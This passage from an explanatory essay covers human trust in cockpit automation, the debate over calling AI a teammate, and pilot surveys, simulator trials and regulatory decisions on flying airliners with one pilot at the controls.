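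Those who accept it generally define a teammate by what it does. Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, start from the observation that people who work together depend on one another's actions. Each must be predictable to the others and open to direction, and all must keep repairing their common understanding as things change. Their challenges are a list of what machines still had to learn, so they set a high standard for the title. O'Neill, McNeese and colleagues require that people and machines depend on one another, have distinct roles and work toward a shared goal, as Chen and colleagues summarise it. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, go further and argue that the social side of human teams is central to teams with machines too. (This is the Lyons who studied pilots' trust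 in Auto GCAS.)

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman rejects the comparison with a teammate in *Human-Centered AI* (2022). He thinks it leads designers to imitate people instead of exploiting what computers do differently, and he prefers to think of even very capable systems as tools under human control. He also insists that responsibility stays with people, which the word "teammate" can obscure. In *Can Robots Be Teammates?* (2007), Groom and Nass argue that robots lack a human-like understanding of others and a sense of self, so people will find them untrustworthy and shut them out of the team. If they are right, the danger is that people will trust robots too little, whereas Shneiderman's argument fits better with the fear that people will trust AI too much.

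The systems that pilots have used complicate both positions. Fighter pilots came to trust Auto GCAS even though it has almost none of the processes that Taylor and Selcon list. It doesn't discuss anything or share the lead, and it does one job in a way that pilots understand. It is hard to call Auto GCAS a teammate by O'Neill's definition. Pilots can evidently trust a machine that is only a good tool, at least where its goal is never in dispute. A definition based on shared goals and mutual dependence is more useful for an associate that re-routes the aircraft or divides tasks with the crew, because the associate and the crew can have conflicting goals.

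### Do the label and the manner change reliance?

In *Can Computers Be Teammates?* (1996), Nass, Fogg and Moon had 56 people work on a problem with a computer. They told some participants that the person and the computer depended on each other for the result, and gave some a shared team identity with the computer. The shared identity alone had no effect. People who believed that they and the computer depended on each other felt part of a team with it, thought its information was better and conformed to it more.

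This supports the view that mutual dependence, rather than a team label, makes a team. It also supports the critics, because the computer's information was no better. People followed it more readily only because of what the experimenters had told them about the relationship. An air force might get the same effect by briefing pilots to think of an associate as sharing their fate, but they would then rely more on its bad advice as well as its good advice.

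Walliser, de Visser and colleagues (2019), in *Team Structure and Team Building Improve Human–Machine Teaming With Autonomous Agents*, tested the framing more directly. Participants worked with a human or a software agent that the researchers presented as either a teammate or a tool. The teammate framing improved people's feelings and behaviour toward their partner, but not performance. In a second experiment, performance improved as well when participants set goals and clarified roles with their partner before starting. Selcon and Taylor would have expected this, since they list clear goals and roles under goals and structure. A pilot who agrees authority levels with an associate before take-off is doing something similar, whether the machine is called a teammate or a tool.

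Human-like appearance and manner affect trust more than the label does. In *Almost Human* (2016), de Visser, Monfort and colleagues gave people advice from a plain computer, an animated character or a human, and the advice gradually became less reliable. Trust lasted longer when the adviser was more human-like. Such lasting trust would keep a crew from abandoning a sound associate after one mistake, but in this study the advice was getting worse, so the people whose trust lasted were worse calibrated.

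Good manners can help an electronic crewmember even if it doesn't pretend to be human. In *Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems*, Parasuraman and Miller (2004) had 16 people, some of them pilots, diagnose engine faults with help from automation while flying a simple simulation. (This Miller is the Honeywell researcher.) The automation was either more reliable or less reliable, and either patient or inclined to interrupt. People diagnosed faults better and trusted the automation more when it was patient. They did about as well with patient but less reliable help as with rude but more reliable help. The patient version spoke at the right time, as the Tornado navigators seemed to do.

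These laboratory studies measured trust, conformity and performance, so they do not settle Shneiderman's point about responsibility. Reising's comparison with a manager is useful here because a manager answers for the work of his staff. But a pilot cannot retrain an associate or find out why it behaves as it does, and may know as little about its flaws as the 737 MAX crews knew about MCAS. A crew that comes to see the associate as a colleague who made a mistake may be slow to ask what the manufacturer got wrong.

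## Airline pilots and AI in place of the second pilot

Most of the associates that military pilots tried were added to a cockpit that kept its usual crew. For airliners, manufacturers have proposed using automation to make up for a pilot who is asleep or not aboard. The software might be much the same in both cases, but its purpose, one of the three parts of Lee and See's model, would differ. Airline pilots who like having automation help them have mostly rejected using it to replace a pilot.

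### Flying with one pilot fewer

European rules require two pilots on commercial flights in any jet and in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs*, a study for EASA, describe two proposed alternatives. Extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO) would keep two pilots aboard but let one sleep during part of the cruise while the other flew alone. Single-pilot operations (SiPO) would have one pilot aboard for the whole flight. Both would need extra automation, and perhaps help from the ground, to be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. An AI that shared the remaining pilot's work and could renegotiate who did what would probably count as level 2B on EASA's scale.

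Airline crews already have periods with only one pilot on duty, such as when one naps for up to 45 minutes while the other flies. In the version of extended minimum-crew operations (eMCO) the researchers studied, the resting pilot would leave the cockpit for up to 150 minutes. The longest flights now carry extra pilots so that two are always on duty, and eMCO might let airlines operate some of those flights with only two pilots.

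Airbus and Dassault asked EASA in 2017 to examine whether airliners could fly with one pilot at the controls, according to Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*. Airbus also worked with Cathay Pacific on Project Connect, which aimed to have a single pilot in the cockpit for most of a long-haul flight by 2025. The two-pilot rule was still in force at the end of that year.

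### How 125 pilots answered

Kranich, Sen and Pötters (2026) asked pilots about both proposals in an online questionnaire for *Pilot Acceptance of Reduced Crew Operations in Commercial Aviation*. They analysed answers from 125 active, former and trainee commercial pilots, 107 of them men. The questions covered willingness to fly under each arrangement, trust in automation and worry about losing work, and pilots could add comments.

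On a scale from 1 to 5, average acceptance was 2.12 for eMCO and 1.59 for SiPO. When the two were combined, 101 of the 125 rejected reduced crews. The table shows how acceptance was related to four other answers, where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Factor | Correlation with acceptance | Statistically reliable? |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in automation | 0.32 | Yes |
| Age | −0.21 | Yes, but less clearly |
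| Flight experience | −0.09 | No |
| Worry about losing work | −0.07 | No |

Pilots who trusted automation more were more willing to fly with a reduced crew, but a correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in willingness. The result for age is less certain because Kranich and colleagues tested eight hypotheses, and one result of that strength among eight could be due to chance. It is also odd that age mattered and flight experience didn't, since older pilots usually have more experience.

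The pilots' comments help explain why trust mattered so little. They wrote mainly about safety in emergencies and losing a colleague who could check their work. Many called automation a valuable support but no replacement for a second pilot. They would consider eMCO if the automation were highly reliable and easy to follow, and they had good support from the ground and clear procedures.

Kranich and colleagues conclude that pilots' judgements about safety drive acceptance more than their career circumstances do. The comments support this, but the study didn't test it statistically, because none of its eight hypotheses concerned perceived safety.

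### When the automation cannot keep up

For *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit*, Zhang, Liu and Hußmann (2021) interviewed four male pilots, who averaged 9,230 flight hours, for about 90 minutes each. Three were test pilots who had flown fighters, and the fourth was a former airline pilot. All were open to AI in principle and could imagine it diagnosing faults or suggesting options, but they thought of it as a single artificial colleague and judged it by the standard of a good copilot.

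The pilots mainly worried that a situation would become too complicated for the system. One had tried a research prototype and said he would have thrown such a copilot off his flight deck, because it did not think ahead. Another expected that alerts prepared for a mission would no longer fit if it changed. The pilot would then have to dismiss bad advice at the busiest time. Human factors researchers call this clumsy automation, which saves effort when there is little to do and adds work when there is a lot.

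The four pilots had less to say about the interface, though they wanted reasons when the system's advice differed from their own view. Zhang and colleagues argue that research on explanations and human-machine teamwork often takes the system's role as given and looks only at how it communicates. Their first design guideline is that an imperfect AI must not add to the workload in situations it can't handle. An aid that pilots can ignore could meet this guideline fairly easily, but a system replacing the second pilot could not, because a pilot who ignored it would have to do both pilots' work alone.

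Zhang and colleagues are confident that more interviews would have given similar results, because all four pilots shared the main concern. But three of the four were test pilots, whose job is to find out where systems fail.

Real emergencies can exceed a system's abilities in this way. Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Replace Copilots on Passenger Jets?*, a report on a 2025 conference in London, describes Qantas flight 32. In 2010 an engine exploded on this Airbus A380, and the debris cut hundreds of cables. The crew had to disregard many messages from the aircraft, including advice to move fuel into damaged tanks. Five pilots happened to be in the cockpit, so the case is better evidence for human judgement than for a crew of exactly two.

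Halawi, Miller and Holley (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, applied the technology acceptance model, which Richardson had used for Auto GCAS, to the US commercial aviation industry. As the model predicts, people who found AI useful and easy to use had a better attitude to it, and their attitude affected whether they intended to use it. In some cases, though, people who found AI more useful trusted it less.

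The AI's purpose might explain that result, because the more an AI can do, the stronger the case for using it instead of a person. The statistical method might also explain it. Halawi and colleagues used path analysis, which estimates many links between attitudes at once. When two attitudes overlap heavily, as perceived usefulness and general opinion of AI probably do, a negative estimate for the separate effect of one can mean little.

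### Nine crews try it in a simulator

As part of EASA's study, nine crews each flew two scenarios with an eMCO segment in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025, *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*). In the first, a passenger fell ill and got worse. In the second, two hydraulic systems failed one after the other. The captain was out of the cockpit both times, so the first officer had to decide when to call for help. The captain came back about two minutes after the call. The trial's procedure then required the captain to stay out of all decisions for the rest of a 15-minute period, to allow for sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking.

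In eight of the 18 runs, the first officer chose a diversion airport alone, and in four of those the crew changed the choice once the captain was back on duty. One first officer picked Lisbon without realising that a closed runway direction would force him to land with a strong tailwind. He noticed the mistake while explaining his decision to the captain. Another flew on towards Iceland while he waited for the captain, which reduced his options in the British Isles. A third disconnected the autopilot by accident and noticed only when another warning sounded. However, all nine handled the hydraulic failures with the right procedures.

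The trials had no runs in which both pilots were present from the start, so it is unclear how many of these mistakes a normal crew would have made. The captains had been in a briefing room or a coffee bar rather than asleep. The crews had only the A350's existing automation, with no AI in the second pilot's place.

Several pilots asked for a system that would recommend a diversion airport based on the weather, the runway and any failures. One captain wanted it to suggest ideas other than his own. NASA's planner did much of this, but NASA intended it for airliners with smaller crews. Pilots could therefore welcome what the planner did and still reject smaller crews.

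### Two ways to count the errors

This may be consistent, because an aid can be worth having and still not justify removing a pilot. In an invented example, a pilot deciding alone picks a poor diversion airport 10 times in 100. A second pilot catches half of these errors, and a new AI aid catches 60% of them. The example assumes that the aid and the second pilot miss errors independently.

| Who checks the choice | Poor choices left, per 100 decisions |
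|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 |
| A second pilot | 5 |
| The aid | 4 |
| A second pilot and the aid | 2 |

A manufacturer could argue that one pilot with the aid does better than today's crew, which is the standard EASA has set. A union could answer that two pilots with the same aid would leave only two errors, so removing one pilot would double the number. Both would be right, because they compare the lone pilot with different crews. If the aid caught only 40% of errors, one pilot with it would leave six, more than today's crew, and the manufacturer would be wrong.

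Real aids are unlikely to cover everything a colleague checks. Rutten and colleagues expect that an aircraft system could cross-check some predictable tasks, and pilots in the A350 trials suggested automatic checks before irreversible actions. For other decisions the lone pilot would have to check their own work, and the study found no technical or procedural solution to this. Speakers at the London conference said pilots also check their perceptions with each other, for instance by asking whether the other heard a strange noise.

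### Workload and an incapacitated pilot

Supporters argue that little happens in cruise. Under the manufacturers' concept, the autopilot stays on and the lone pilot calls the other back from rest if the workload becomes too high. Results from the medical scenario partly support this argument. First officers rated their mental workload at a median of only 4 out of 10, and those who called the captain early reported a lower workload than those who waited.

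The hydraulic failures were harder, and three of the nine first officers rated their mental workload above 8. Pilots said the workload would have been much worse in an older, less automated Airbus. Sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, can last up to 35 minutes, so a captain woken to help may not be much help at first. Most captains in the trials began helping before the full 15 minutes had passed. That eased the first officer's workload, but on a real flight it could mean a half-awake captain taking part in decisions.

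Too little work is also a problem. In a separate A320 simulator experiment for EASA, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the eMCO segment, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Pilots also cannot leave their seat while alone, and healthy pilots average little more than two hours between toilet breaks.

AVweb's *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots* (2026) reports on a newer survey by the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions. Of the 7,200 pilots who answered, 76.8% had at least one microsleep while operating an aircraft in the previous four weeks. A colleague who is awake makes such a lapse far less dangerous. Supporters of eMCO could also cite this figure, since the proposal gives pilots more chances to sleep properly, but Rutten and colleagues could not say whether pilots would end up better rested.

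In a 1971 simulation, crewmembers took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a fellow pilot had become subtly incapacitated. The manufacturers told EASA's researchers that eMCO aircraft would monitor the pilot on duty, wake the other pilot if necessary and keep flying steadily in the meantime, but gave no details of how the monitoring would work. *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2025), which the US pilots' union reprinted from a medical journal, argues that sensors for this purpose are either unavailable or not reliable enough. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but they would take seven or eight minutes on average to discover a collapse, and cargo flights may have no cabin crew.

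A delay of several minutes may be acceptable in cruise if the autopilot is working and the pilot is unconscious. The delay is more serious if the pilot is confused and still operating the controls, or if the cabin loses pressure. At 35,000 feet, people can then typically act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds, and the resting pilot would have to wake up and put on a mask in that time.

Better monitoring would need more data about the pilot's body, and Rutten and colleagues expect pilots to refuse intrusive sensors. Acceptance here also depends on what pilots think the system is for. A camera that detects drowsiness could protect the pilot, or it could give the airline evidence for disciplinary action. In the union's survey, only 11.9% said they trusted their airline's system for reporting fatigue.

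### Jobs and savings

Airlines would save money with fewer pilots, and supporters say smaller crews would also ease a pilot shortage. The European Cockpit Association argues in a position paper that aviation safety tends to suffer when economic gain is the main goal. Critics could reply that unions are protecting their members' jobs. Kranich and colleagues found no link between worry about work and acceptance, but this is weak evidence that job interest plays no part. Their scale for that worry was not very reliable, even after they dropped one question, and with 125 people the true correlation could plausibly be as strong as the one they found for age. A pilot might also oppose smaller crews for the sake of the profession without fearing for their own job.

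Rutten and colleagues expect no economic benefit from eMCO because they assume that the limits on how long pilots may fly will stay the same. The largest savings would come from flying with two pilots where airlines now need three or four, which would probably require changing those limits. Without that change, airlines have less reason to want eMCO.

Pilots in the A350 trials worried that longer limits would affect their decisions. If a flight could reach its destination legally only because each pilot had rested in turn, calling a colleague early might mean landing somewhere else. First officers already expected to feel awkward about waking a captain for a false alarm, and the possibility of landing elsewhere would add to the pressure to wait.

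### Where the parties stand

EASA has become more cautious about eMCO. Its 2023 rulemaking project was meant to produce rules for safe eMCO, but in January 2025 EASA switched the project to advanced cockpit technology, as Digi24's *Autoritatea de reglementare a UE dă înapoi în ce privește autorizarea zborurilor* reports. The last permanent director had openly supported eMCO, and a new director had taken over from interim leadership in 2024. Mexico Business News' *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (2025) reports that the decision was delayed by three years from its original target of 2027.

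In June 2025 EASA announced that researchers in its study could not sufficiently demonstrate that, with current cockpits, eMCO is as safe as flying with two pilots. EASA now wants manufacturers to prove a "smart cockpit", with aids that reduce workload and monitor the crew, in normal two-pilot flying before it considers smaller crews. This could make it harder for manufacturers to justify smaller crews, because once the aids are in service, a regulator may compare a lone pilot with two pilots who have the same aids (the last row of the table above).

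The international pilots' federation said the result validated its concerns but was "not a final verdict", according to Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. Its caution is sensible, because the study tested existing cockpits and no AI that could do a second pilot's work. The European Cockpit Association expects the commercial pressure to continue. In *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns*, the trade magazine AFM expected Airbus to carry on with its research.

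The parties also have little trust in one another. Airline pilots have had less chance to come to trust the engineers than the Auto GCAS test pilots had. *Final report on stakeholder engagement* (Rouwhorst, 2025) records that the researchers consulted pilots' associations and manufacturers together. It adds that the subject was so sensitive that EASA kept the project out of public conferences and had it stop updating its website. The researchers could not examine the systems that manufacturers had in mind.

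### How far to believe the surveys

The pilots who answered Kranich and colleagues were judging a kind of flying that airlines don't yet offer, so their answers are predictions, based partly on what unions and manufacturers have told them. Such predictions can change with experience. Fighter pilots came to accept Auto GCAS, but that system didn't replace a pilot, so airline pilots may not change their minds as readily.

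The wording of a question also affects the answers. Most pilots in the earlier survey by Miller, Holley and colleagues were confident in AI's decisions, which doesn't contradict the 2026 result because a pilot can think well of AI and still want a human colleague. None of these studies directly tested the effect of purpose, which researchers could do by describing the same software to one group of pilots as an aid for a two-pilot crew and to another as cover for an absent pilot.

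Volunteers may also differ from other pilots. If pilots were split evenly on smaller crews, but opponents were four times as likely to respond, 80% of responses would be against, close to the 81% Kranich and colleagues found. A fourfold difference is large, so most pilots probably do object, but the true share could be well below 81%. The union's fatigue survey has the same weakness despite its 7,200 responses, because tired pilots had more reason to reply.

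Attitudes may also be a poor guide to behaviour, as the Army's experiment with 17 aviators suggested. A lone pilot on an eMCO flight could get a second pilot only by waking one, so the time the pilot waited before calling would indicate reliance on an AI aid. The A350 trials recorded those calls. A later trial could add an AI aid that sometimes gives bad advice and test whether pilots wait longer with it.
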